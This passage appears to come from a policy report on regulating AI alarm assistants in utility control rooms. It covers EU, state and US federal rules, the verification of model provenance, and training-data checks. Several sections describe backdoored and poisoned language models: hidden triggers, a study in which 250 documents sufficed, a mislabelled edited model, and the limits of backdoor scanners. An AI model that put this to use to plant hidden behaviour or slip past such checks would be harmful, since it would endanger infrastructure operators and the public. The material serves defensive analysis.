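The most concrete objection is the cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk tools. Split among 40 utilities, the higher figure is about €1,000 each, which few would notice. But a utility that built its own tool, or a start-up with one customer, would bear the full amount. The Act lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form, though this reduces the paperwork more than the testing.

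Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and that the July changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the burden without removing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. Neither side has much evidence from control rooms yet, because the main duties haven't applied to any tool. The delay weakens the claim that one general law is quicker than amending each sector's rules. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, so utilities will have waited more than six years for its high-risk duties, longer than pipeline operators have so far waited for TSA's permanent rule.

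The vague categories are the more serious problem for utilities. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, describes a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk class. A narrow category spares harmless tools, and the final guidelines could fix the contradictory examples. NERC's 15-minute test also leaves the same assistant's classification in doubt, but a NERC auditor can examine how the utility classified it. A European vendor that decides its product isn't a safety component has no duty under the Act to record why, and nobody may review that decision until something goes wrong.

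### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's law avoids the cost and delay by requiring very little. The legislature passed the Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, in 2025, mainly to protect private use of computers. The act lets state and local governments restrict people's lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

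If a company uses a critical AI system to control all or part of a critical facility, one section of the law requires it to develop a reasonable risk management policy. When writing the policy, the company must consider the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, an AI standard from the International Organization for Standardization, or another recognised framework. The company writes the policy after it deploys the system, so the law doesn't require anyone to consider the risks beforehand.

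Montana's law probably doesn't cover the alarm assistant, because the assistant advises the operator and controls nothing. The law would be much more likely to cover a tool that set chemical doses at a water plant. The plant's owner would then have to consider NIST's framework, which covers the origin of models, the quality of data and monitoring after installation. The owner would not have to follow the framework, though, and could read the section on third-party models, decide it was impractical and still have a reasonable policy.

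A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, so companies don't have to write two plans. The law doesn't require the federal plan to discuss AI. A pipeline operator could presumably rely on its TSA security plan, and a larger water utility might try to rely on the emergency response plan it wrote under section 1433.

The law names no agency to collect or review the policies and sets no penalty for failing to write one. It could still matter in court after an accident, when an injured person's lawyer would ask to see the policy. The rest of the act may make stricter rules harder to adopt. If a Montana agency tried to bar untested models from control rooms, a company could argue that the ban restricted its lawful use of computing and wasn't narrow enough. Public safety would be a strong justification, but the agency would still have to show that the ban was narrow enough.

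Other states' AI laws mostly have different aims. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. A California law passed the same year directs the state's emergency services office to analyse the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, but it places no requirements on utilities' vendors. New York's order for an inventory of utility AI goes further than Montana's act in one respect, by requiring companies to send their answers to a regulator.

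## Can a buyer verify where a model came from?

NERC's CIP-010 standard requires a grid company to check who sent a file and that nobody altered it on the way. People who think the existing standards are enough would apply only this check to an AI tool. The European Union would go further for high-risk tools and make the vendor document any pre-trained model inside the product. The two sides disagree about whether checking a tool's delivery gives the buyer enough information about the tool itself.

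Stopping at the software check is easier to defend than it may sound. A utility that buys an ordinary control program doesn't know who wrote all of its code either, and relies on the vendor to have chosen well. Signatures are also good at exposing a swapped file, and swapping a file may be the easiest attack. Knowing a model's history doesn't show that it works.

If a vendor lists its ordinary software components by name and version, the buyer can look each one up in public databases of known flaws, but there is no comparable database of bad model weights.

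### What a signature proves

Suppose the utility receives the July update of version A of the alarm assistant, which consists of a program and a large file of weights. If both pass the signature and hash checks, they are the files the vendor released.

The vendor may have downloaded its foundation model from a public repository in the spring. Someone could have altered that copy or labelled it with the wrong developer's name. The original developer may also have trained the model on bad data, or one of its employees may have planted a hidden behaviour, such as ranking one kind of alarm last whenever a certain phrase appears. Researchers have produced behaviour like this in experiments by poisoning training data. In all of these cases, the July package would still carry a valid signature.

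The utility can't verify the model's origin without relying on the vendor by checking the file against the developer's published hash. Training the model further on the utility's alarm logs or compressing it to run on a smaller computer changes the weights, and changing even one weight gives the file a completely different hash. Even an honest vendor's file would therefore fail to match.

Some companies customise a model by adding a small file, called an adapter, without changing the developer's weights. If the vendor delivered the weights and the adapter separately, the utility could check the weights against the developer's hash and would have to trust the vendor only about the adapter. This solves only part of the problem, because an adapter can still change the assistant's behaviour a great deal.

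With version B, the utility has no file to check. It can confirm that it is connected to the vendor's server, but not which model produces the responses.

### Signed models and lists of ingredients

Model signing extends the signature back to the model's developer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for it in 2025 with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. A large model is usually a folder of many files. The tool computes a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes, so anyone checking the model can immediately detect a missing or altered file. The signer can use a long-lived key or log in with an ordinary account. If they use an account, a public log records the signature, so the account's owner can spot signatures they didn't make. Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its catalogue.

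Signing helps the vendor most, because the vendor downloads the foundation model. For the utility to benefit, the vendor would have to check the developer's signature, keep the result, and sign a statement that it made its own model file from the developer's. The utility would still have to trust the vendor's statement. That statement would be more reliable if the computing service that ran the training produced it automatically, since an employee would then find it harder to enter the wrong model.

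Vendors can write an AI bill of materials in either of two main machine-readable formats. SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, added AI and dataset sections in 2024, with entries for a model's type, training process, known limitations and training data. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023. It can record a model's test results, its datasets and a "pedigree" that names the earlier models it came from. A buyer could use either format to answer the question about the alarm assistant, if the vendor filled in the entry correctly.

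Even vendors often can't verify where a model came from. A 2024 Stanford study of about 75,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, found that only 44% had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. Those models accounted for about 90% of downloads, so a vendor using a popular model would usually find a description to copy into its list, but the repository wouldn't have checked the claims in it.

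Governments have proposed minimum contents for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The Commerce Department's 2021 list covers ordinary software and includes each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. In 2025, CISA proposed adding a hash for each component. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have worked on a version for AI, with entries for models and datasets.

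| Tool | What it records | Who uses it | What remains the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature or hash on the package | That the file is the one the vendor released | Utilities, at installation | Everything before the release |
| Model signing | Who signed a set of model files, and a hash for each | Developers, and companies that download their models | How the signer made the model, and what the vendor did with it |
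| AI bill of materials (SPDX or CycloneDX) | The model, its ancestors, its datasets and its tests | Software vendors and their larger customers | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Government minimum elements | The least a list should contain | Agencies, and vendors that sell to them | The same, plus anything the minimum omits |

### How often models are tampered with or mislabelled

Most of the evidence comes from public repositories and concerns malicious code, which is easier to find than malicious weights. Files in some model formats can run a program when someone opens them. In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that would do harm this way, for example by giving an outsider control of the computer. Other researchers probably made some of them to test the site's defences.

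A larger scan by Protect AI, working with Hugging Face, had covered 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and flagged 51,700 models (roughly 4%) as unsafe or suspicious. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, because scanners also flag unusual but harmless code. A utility could require a newer format that stores only numbers. These formats remove most of the danger from malicious code, but they don't prevent harmful behaviour encoded in the numbers themselves.

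Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated that problem in 2023. It edited the open model GPT-J-6B to name the wrong person as the first on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the change. A signature would have helped only a buyer who knew exactly which name to expect. This single staged case shows that the attack works, but it isn't evidence that anyone is using it against utilities.

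Some commercial services also mislabel models. In 2024, Stanford researchers sent the same prompts to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and compared the answers statistically with those from the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave measurably different answers. The cause may often have been compression to save money. A vendor might not think that worth mentioning, but a utility using the altered model would want to know.

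None of these figures measures the share of control-room products built on a tampered model, which could be zero. The scans cover everything anyone uploads, including student projects, whereas a serious vendor would pick a well-known model from an established developer.

### Rules based on country

A government can avoid much of this difficulty by asking who controls the developer instead of what is in the file. A buyer can't see a hidden behaviour, but it can often find out which government could order a developer to plant one. Intelligence agencies may also know things about a supplier that a questionnaire wouldn't reveal, and a single national decision means small utilities don't have to investigate for themselves.

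On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed order 14421, which is based on this idea, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). The White House first posted it as 14420, and early commentary used that number, but 14420 is an August 10 order on childhood vaccines.

The order prohibits buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-produced equipment for the bulk power system if the Energy Secretary finds that a "Covered Foreign Entity" is behind the equipment or its associated software, digital services, maintenance or remote access, and that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, such as sabotage or malicious remote action. Covered entities include countries under a US arms embargo and companies subject to their governments. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 embargoed countries, of which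 only China sells the power industry a wide range of equipment.

A 2020 order on the same subject didn't cover software or equipment already in service, as Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026) explains. It expired after a year without producing any implementing rules. The new emergency will lapse in August 2027 unless the president continues it.

Suppliers are hard to trace even for hardware. Exiger, which sells supply-chain mapping, found seven makers of high-voltage transformers that bought electronic components directly from China or Hong Kong (*EO 14421*, 2026). A buyer couldn't have learned that from the maker's name on the transformer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues that software is harder to trace because different companies in different countries may write, host, update and remotely access it. The order doesn't require a bill of materials that would record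 any of this.

### A Chinese model in an American product

Suppose an Ohio company builds version A on a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. It trains the model further in Ohio and sells the assistant to a transmission company.

The Chinese laboratory is subject to a covered government, so its model might well meet the test for software "developed" by a covered entity. The vendor would reply that it had changed the model and that the product was its own. Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association expects questions about this point. She told Utility Dive that the industry needs much more clarity on what counts as designed and developed by a covered entity (*Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, 2026).

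The vendor has a better argument, though, because the prohibition applies to foreign-produced equipment, which the order defines as an article "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". Software comes under the order through its association with a listed item, such as an industrial control system. If a US factory assembled the control system and an Ohio company produced the assistant, neither seems to be foreign-produced, whatever model the assistant uses. The same assistant, with identical weights, could be covered if it came preinstalled on a control system assembled in Germany.

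On its plain wording, the order probably doesn't cover the Ohio product, but the law firm Pillsbury warns that a US-assembled product may still raise concerns through its components, firmware or update channels. The Energy Department could support that reading by treating a model as an article in its own right. It might then face a legal challenge, because the emergency-powers law behind the order doesn't let a president block imports of "information or informational materials". It is unsettled whether freely published weights count as information.

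Other federal rules regulate the contents of a product more closely. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which Morgan Lewis (2026) likens to the order, bans certain software because of its developer's ties to China or Russia. It exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified the software for its own product and kept the result private, as the Ohio vendor did. The exemption also requires readable source code, and model weights are not source code.

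The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has proposed refusing approval to devices that contain software or firmware from companies on its list of security risks. It has also asked for comments on bills of materials and on white-labelling, in which a company sells another's product under its own name. A smart meter with a built-in model could need FCC approval, but the alarm assistant wouldn't, because it is software, not a device.

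### Equipment already installed

The order lets the Energy Secretary set conditions on using or updating foreign-made or foreign-operated equipment that utilities installed before August 26. The word "operated" could matter for version B, since a vendor might run an American-made system with staff in a covered country. Before ordering a utility to disconnect or replace anything, the Secretary must consider reliability and whether a secure replacement exists.

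In September the Energy Department asked the industry how to use this power. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) lists four questions on installed equipment.

- **D-1:** which facts owners record about each item, such as its manufacturer, country of manufacture, firmware version and remote-access routes, and how to estimate its origin when records are missing
- **D-2:** which measures short of removal work, for example isolating the item, replacing its firmware or changing vendors
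- **D-3:** what the department should weigh before ordering a disconnection, including reliability and the supply of replacements
- **D-4:** how to check that a protective measure keeps working over time

The facts listed under D-1 don't include a model's developer, so a utility could have a perfect record of every relay and server and still not know which of them ran a Chinese model. Replacing a foundation model also seems harder than replacing firmware, because the vendor might have to retrain and retest the whole assistant.

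Comments closed on October 9, and the department is due to publish rules by December 24, 2026. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists supply chain tracing among the topics, so the rules could fill some of these gaps. They could also create a list of approved vendors, which would help small buyers, although a vendor could change its model after being listed.

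Industry representatives told Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, that rules should depend on what equipment can do, not where it comes from. This objection has some force for AI models, since an open-weight model running on a server with no outside connection can't send anything to its developer, while an American vendor with careless remote access could let an attacker in. But rules based on origin deal better with the risk of planted behaviour, which needs no outside connection and which someone would have to find before a test of function could catch it.

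### FERC's supply-chain rulemaking

FERC declined an opportunity to write country-based rules. In 2020 it opened an inquiry into equipment from companies that the government had identified as national security risks. It closed the inquiry on September 18, 2025, in the same document that concluded its broader supply-chain rulemaking, docket RM24-4. That rulemaking produced *Order No. 912* (2025), which gives NERC 18 months, until March 2027, to submit new or modified standards.

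The order concerns how well utilities' plans identify and respond to supply-chain risks. It also extends the supply-chain standards to Protected Cyber Assets, the other devices on a protected network. For version A, a utility that put the assistant inside its security perimeter would then need to cover it in its CIP-013 plan even if the assistant didn't meet the 15-minute test.

FERC proposed in 2024 that utilities should validate the information vendors give them. Unless NERC's new standards include that step, a utility will still be able to file a vendor's answers about where a model came from without checking them. Even if the standards do include it, the utility would need a way to check claims about a model, and the tools for that are new.

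### Which rules cover provenance

| Rules | What they require about origin | Would the buyer learn whose model it is? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC CIP-010 and CIP-013 | Check the source of the software; assess vendor risk | Only if the utility chooses to ask |
| Executive Order 14421 | Nothing from the buyer yet; the Energy Department can investigate ties to covered countries | Depends on the coming rules |
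| TSA pipeline directives | No record of a model's origin | No |
| Section 1433, for water | A risk assessment, with no specific question on origin | No |
| Section 524B, for medical devices | A software bill of materials from the maker | Not necessarily, since it lists software |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | Documentation of pre-trained parts | The authorities can; the buyer may not |
| CISA's joint guidance | Asking vendors about the supply chain of their models | Yes, if the utility asks and the vendor answers |

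Meeting one of these requirements doesn't mean a utility has met another. Pillsbury notes that following NERC's standards gives a utility no safe harbour under the executive order, so it could check every signature correctly and still have to disconnect the product.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from checking vendors' labels against their models. In 2025, researchers at the National University of Singapore tried a method for this. It compares two models' answers to many prompts and tests whether they are more alike than those of unrelated models would be. It doesn't need access to the weights, so it could work on version B. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs it identified as related were related, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. Those models were small by current standards, and a vendor might hide a model's origin by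 training it further until the resemblance faded.

A national laboratory could buy 50 control-room products, ask each vendor which model is inside, and run such a test on all of them. If every vendor answered correctly, a signature and a written answer would probably be enough for most purchases. If five answered incorrectly, even by honest mistake, the case for a bill of materials that someone checks would be much stronger.

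Even if a label names the right foundation model, that model could contain a planted behaviour. To study this, the laboratory could build 40 copies of the alarm assistant, half of them on a foundation model it had tampered with, and give them to utilities as normal signed releases. All 40 would pass the signature check, so the experiment would measure how many of the 20 tampered copies the utilities caught by replaying old storms, reading the bill of materials or asking the vendor. If storm replays caught nearly all of them, utilities would do better to spend their money on testing than on tracing where a model came from.

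## Can anyone check the data a model was trained on?

A utility could know exactly which foundation model its alarm assistant uses and still know almost nothing about the model's training data. The European Union and the FDA both ask about data, but American rules for control rooms don't cover it. A sensible defence of this omission is that the buyer needs an assistant that ranks alarms correctly, whatever text it learned from. States similarly license water operators by examining them, without asking which textbooks they read. But an exam covers only what the examiners thought to include, and bad training data can cause faults in situations no one tested.

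The alarm assistant was trained on general text and the utility's alarm logs. Only the developer can inspect the general text, and even the vendor may never have seen it. The utility's staff can inspect the logs, and they are probably the only people who would recognise a mistake in them. The assistant also uses live readings, which don't change the model unless the vendor adds them to the logs for a later update.

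### How little altered text can change a large model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is a huge amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach a model to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

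The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in the step the alarm vendor does itself, adjusting a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They adjusted an open model from Meta and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of altered examples, and adding clean data made little difference. Without the phrase, the altered models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as models adjusted on clean data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, reported a similar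 result for medicine. A version of GPT-4o adjusted on altered medical data scored about the same on standard medical exams as one adjusted on clean data.

Producing gibberish is very different from hiding one particular overload alarm, and Anthropic describes the behaviours in the 250-document experiments as simple and low-stakes. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether these behaviours would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The work shows that a large training set gives less protection than people had thought, but not that anyone could control a utility's assistant this way.

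### Altered data in water and grid models

The evidence from utilities concerns smaller, specialised models. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) studied 11 programs that detect attacks on a water-treatment plant. Each learns what normal operation looks like and flags anything different. The data came from a working testbed that researchers use for security experiments.

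The team added records of attacks to the training data as if they were normal, then tested each detector on clean data. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined the share of attacks caught with the share of warnings that were right. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data cut the best detector's score from 0.881 to 0.440. Three others that had scored well also lost more than half their scores. Four simpler methods, which had started between 0.73 and 0.81, never lost more than 0.07, even when the added records reached 10%. A buyer who compared the detectors only after training on clean data would have preferred several of the fragile ones.

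An ordinary accuracy test exposed this damage immediately, which supports the argument for testing the model rather than regulating its data. Accuracy tests usually reveal crude tampering. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that wrong labels on 20% of a set of handwritten digits lowered one model's accuracy by about seven percentage points, but another's by less than one. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of industrial systems, cites a case in which accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.5% and recovered to 96.7% after filtering. The review notes that this attack assumed direct access to the training data, which ordinary security is supposed to prevent.

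Forecasting models have proved harder to test. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered the training data of a model that forecasts the output of solar panels and other small generators on a local distribution network. On ordinary inputs, the model's error was close to a clean model's (0.050 against 0.046 on one of the four simulated networks). When a planted pattern appeared in the recent readings, its forecasts led the software that schedules the network to make worse decisions. In one scheduling task, running costs averaged 18.5% above the best achievable, compared with 1.3% for the clean model.

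The researchers also ran two anomaly detectors over the altered data, and both performed at about chance. *TimeGuard* (2026) found much the same for tools that look for suspicious inputs while a forecaster is running. On road-traffic data, three existing tools scored between 0.36 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker would have to alter both the training data and the later readings, so good network security gives a utility some defence. But a utility that relied on accuracy tests would probably have accepted the altered forecaster.

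The risk may be greatest for models that keep learning from a plant's own readings, though study results conflict. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) showed that gradual changes could lead a regularly retrained detector to accept a false tank level. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested similar attacks on data from the water testbed and found that the detectors mostly resisted them. In three cases, adding two related sensors to the model blocked the attack completely, probably because a false reading then had to agree with other measurements, such as the flow into the tank. Adding a plant's existing sensors to the model is an inexpensive precaution.

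Rules on training data would not help if someone changed only the live readings, which can mislead a model even if its training data was perfect. Chen and Tan (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, pushed demand forecasts up or down by altering only the temperatures from an online weather service. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) extends the problem to the forecasts a utility uses when it restores power after an outage.

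### Bad data without an attacker

Most bad training data is probably accidental. Ozbek and colleagues point out that attack records could end up among the normal ones through missing labels or careless merging of files. If a valve stuck for three and a half days, about one per cent of a year, and nobody marked the records, a detector trained on that year would learn that a stuck valve is normal. The harm would probably be narrower than in the experiment, which mixed in many kinds of attack, but it would affect the detection of a fault the plant had already had.

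Accurate data can also be too old. For example, a utility's alarm assistant might have learned from five years of logs, recorded when the network had hardly any large batteries. It could find the right cause in 95% of ordinary faults but only 50% of those involving batteries, because the logs contain so few battery faults.

| | Share of faults involving batteries | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
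| Test on the old logs | 2% | 94.1% |
| Two years later | 30% | 81.5% |

The assistant now gets the cause wrong about three times as often, though nobody has changed the model or the data. Testing it on recent faults would have revealed the problem, and so would asking whether the logs still represented the network. Checking where the logs came from would not have, because they were genuine.

### The 2025 guidance on AI data

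The most specific official advice is *AI Data Security*, which NSA published in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping a signed ledger of each dataset's origin and every change to it, to which entries can be added but not changed. It advises anyone who stores or sends data to compute a hash, and anyone who revises it to sign the new version. If the database's certificate fails its check when training starts, it advises the organisation to stop and audit the database.

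A utility could apply this to its alarm logs fairly easily. An engineer exports June's logs, records the hash and signs the file. The vendor checks the hash and signature before using the logs for the July update. If an operator later notices that the logs list the wrong line for a June storm, the engineer signs a corrected version and the ledger shows who changed what. These records don't prove that the logs were right, but if an update behaves oddly, someone can find out which data went into it.

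NSA also tells operators to watch for drift, where live data gradually comes to differ from the training data, as it did with the batteries. It suggests that slow changes in performance usually indicate drift and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule is unreliable in a control room, because connecting a large battery plant can change the alarms overnight, and the altered forecaster showed almost no change on ordinary inputs. An investigator would do better to check what changed on the network that week.

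Later research also undercuts NSA's advice that, if there are only a few altered examples, developers can add more clean data to outnumber them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data hardly weakened the attack.

The guidance is least helpful on foundation models. It suggests that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer that barely checked the data could truthfully sign one. NSA concedes that filtering bad material out of web-scale data is "a best-effort endeavor" and that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods. It also reports that about $1,000 is often enough to gain control of a damaging share of some widely used public datasets. It tells organisations that can't properly investigate web-crawled data not to use it for now. A rural cooperative that applied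 the same caution to models trained on such data could buy hardly any language models.

The guidance is optional. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that infrastructure operators are "encouraged" to review it.

### What the rules require

| Rules | Confidentiality | Accuracy of live data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC standards | Protect information that would help an attacker (CIP-011) | Judge the quality of readings and tell operators when it is poor (TOP-010, IRO-018) | Nothing |
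| TSA pipeline directives | TSA withholds the plans it collects | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| PHMSA control-room rules | Nothing specific | Displays must match field equipment, and safety alarms must be accurate | Nothing |
| Section 1433, for water | The utility keeps its own assessment | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| FDA device review | Most of the maker's application stays private | Part of testing the device | The FDA may see details that buyers don't |
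| EU AI Act, for high-risk tools | Authorities must respect trade secrets | Users must check that inputs they control suit the tool | Must be relevant and representative (Article 10) |
| 2025 data guidance | Recommends encryption and access controls | Recommends monitoring inputs | Recommends signed records and certificates |

American utility rules are fairly good at keeping a utility's data secret. On the grid and in pipelines, they are also fairly good at keeping live readings accurate, but none covers training data. Regulators could address part of this problem without a new AI law. NERC already requires a quality procedure for live data and could extend it to any logs a company supplies for training. A pipeline operator already compiles a monthly list of false and inhibited alarms under PHMSA's rules, and could give that list to its vendor so that the model doesn't learn from those alarms.

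Confidentiality can also make training data harder to check. If a grid company's logs count as protected information, an outside expert needs authorised access before checking them for errors. This is manageable for one expert and one utility, but harder when a vendor has pooled logs from 40 utilities and none of them has agreed to let the others' auditors see its data.

### Should vendors have to disclose their data?

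Vendors can have good reasons not to disclose training data. An alarm vendor that licenses a foundation model may own little of value besides its records of past storms, which a competitor could copy if they were published. Publishing them might also show an attacker how its customers' substations respond to faults. The vendor can't disclose the general text that the developer used to train the foundation model, because it doesn't have it.

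They can also argue that disclosing the training data wouldn't work. In the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 altered documents came to about 420,000 tokens (pieces of words) out of 260 billion. Nobody at a utility could find them by reading, so even a complete copy of the data would provide little assurance.

This argument is strong for the developer's text but much weaker for the utility logs. The useful questions about the logs are simple, such as which years they cover, how many storms they include and who corrected the operators' mistakes. A vendor could answer them on one page without revealing any individual alarm.

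Secrecy also makes faults harder for researchers to find. *EnThM* (2026), a paper on detecting electricity theft, explains that infrastructure operators usually withhold such data and their security test results for fear of attacks. Its experiments therefore used simulations and public datasets, including one on household electricity use. Ozbek and colleagues worked with a single testbed and caution against applying their results to every plant.

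One compromise is for the vendor to give details to a regulator confidentially. The FDA works this way, and TSA already handles pipeline security plans that it won't publish. The filing could say how much data came from each kind of network and what the vendor removed. Regulators would need staff time to review it, though, and TSA's 32 staff hours for a whole security plan leave little time for a dataset.

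Another is an independent audit of the model. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could examine the weights without seeing any logs, using scanners that look for planted behaviour. These scanners have improved quickly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme, reports that one scanner got a perfect score without any tuning on a set of language models, about half of them altered. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how a model's weights changed when someone adjusted it. Its method caught every altered model. An early version also flagged two of six clean models, but a correction fixed this. The models were small, and a method that looks only at the adjustment would probably miss something already hidden in the foundation model.

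Scanners have two limits that matter to utilities. The one in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that customers reach only through a vendor's service. A customer with version B of the assistant would need the vendor to give the auditor access. The scanner also works best when the planted phrase always produces the same response. It relies on the tendency of altered models to leak their planted data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a model with a vaguer trigger, obsessive writing about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. Hiding one type of alarm in one type of storm seems closer to this vaguer case. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

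A utility can do the cheapest check alone, by withholding some of its logs from the vendor and testing the assistant on them. It should withhold whole months, including the most recent, because readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, and withholding a random selection would let the model train on near-copies of the test data. On 200 withheld faults, an assistant that is 85% accurate would make about 30 mistakes, while one that met a vendor's claim of 95% would make about 10. Telling 93% from 95% would take far more faults than most utilities have.

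A regulator could require this test without asking any vendor to disclose anything, and it would have caught the battery problem. But a small utility may record only a few dozen serious faults a year, so it would have to pool its held-back logs with its neighbours'. The test would also miss a planted phrase, which would almost certainly not appear in the utility's own records.

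## Who finds out when a vendor changes the model?

A test on withheld logs measures one version of the alarm assistant. If the vendor replaces the model a week later, the result describes software the utility no longer runs, but the utility will keep relying on that result unless someone notices the change.

Grid companies already manage changes through a procedure called change control, in which one person requests a change, another authorises it, and staff test and document it. A defender of the existing standards would say that a new model is just another change for that procedure, and that a separate one for AI would only give the same engineers more forms. Keirsten Brager, who writes for Ampyx Cyber, agrees that utilities have mature processes for managing change, but worries that many changes to AI never enter them. For example, a vendor may switch on a new ability in software that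 passed review long ago, or staff may link a tool to records that nobody considered when approving it.

### Seven ways the assistant can change

The table lists seven ways the alarm assistant could change after the utility approves it, and shows whether a comparison with the CIP-010 baseline (the utility's record of software, network ports and patches) would reveal each one.

| Change | Baseline, version A (on site) | Baseline, version B (vendor's servers) | What else might reveal it |
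|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, retrained on recent logs | Yes in a numbered release, perhaps not in a separate file | No | Replaying old alarms |
| New base model, same product name | A new version number at most, not whose model it is | No | Release notes, replaying old alarms |
| Altered instructions (the standing text that tells a language model how to answer) | Usually not, if they sit in a settings file | No | A changed hash on the file, in version A |
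| New data connection | Only if it opens a new port | Only if it opens a port at the utility's end | Firewall rules, network monitoring |
| Wider permissions | No | No | Access reviews |
| Feature switched on remotely | No, if the code was already there | No | A new button on the operator's screen |
| Learning from live data | No, unless the utility tracks the weights file | No | A changed hash with no update to explain it |

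Other CIP standards make up for some of this. Under CIP-005, a new connection to version A needs a firewall rule with a stated reason. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* distinguishes CIP-010's baseline of settings from the baseline of normal behaviour that utilities will keep under CIP-015, the network-monitoring standard. A first-time connection should stand out against the CIP-015 baseline. If the utility blocks all traffic between version A and the vendor, the vendor can't switch anything on remotely.

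The changes these standards miss are mostly inside the model. Learning from live data may be the hardest to manage, because the assistant changes without anyone deciding to change it, so there is nothing to request or authorise. A utility could reasonably refuse to buy a control-room tool that works this way.

### Does a model update leave the baseline untouched?

According to Ampyx Cyber, Brager argued in October 2026 that a vendor can update the model behind a tool without changing any element of the baseline in CIP-010-4, the version now in force.

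For version A, a utility's baseline appears to miss new model weights that arrive as a loose data file, but not weights that arrive inside a numbered release, because the release changes the version in the utility's records. NERC's definition of a protected device includes its data, but the baseline has no entry for data. A utility could therefore keep a perfect baseline, receive a loose weights file, and honestly report that nothing had changed.

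In Version B, a utility that has classified the assistant as outside the CIP standards keeps no baseline for it. If the standards cover the assistant, the vendor's new software probably alters the baseline, and the utility breaks the standard without knowing. Better record-keeping wouldn't help, because the utility has nothing to record until the vendor tells it about the change.

Brager has sensible advice for utilities that want to go further, though an auditor can't enforce it. Brager lists the evidence to keep when a model's version changes: the provider, the model's identifier, the date, the release notes, the test results and the decision on whether to go back to the old version. Brager also suggests asking whether the change expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or do. If a new release lets an operator restore supply by clicking on the assistant's suggestion, the utility should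 reassess the system's impact rating.

### The standard that drops the baseline

NERC has already decided to remove the baseline, for reasons that have little to do with AI. The replacement, CIP-010-5, is part of the virtualization package that FERC approved in March. It takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) sets out three dates on which companies may switch early, the first of which was in late November 2026.

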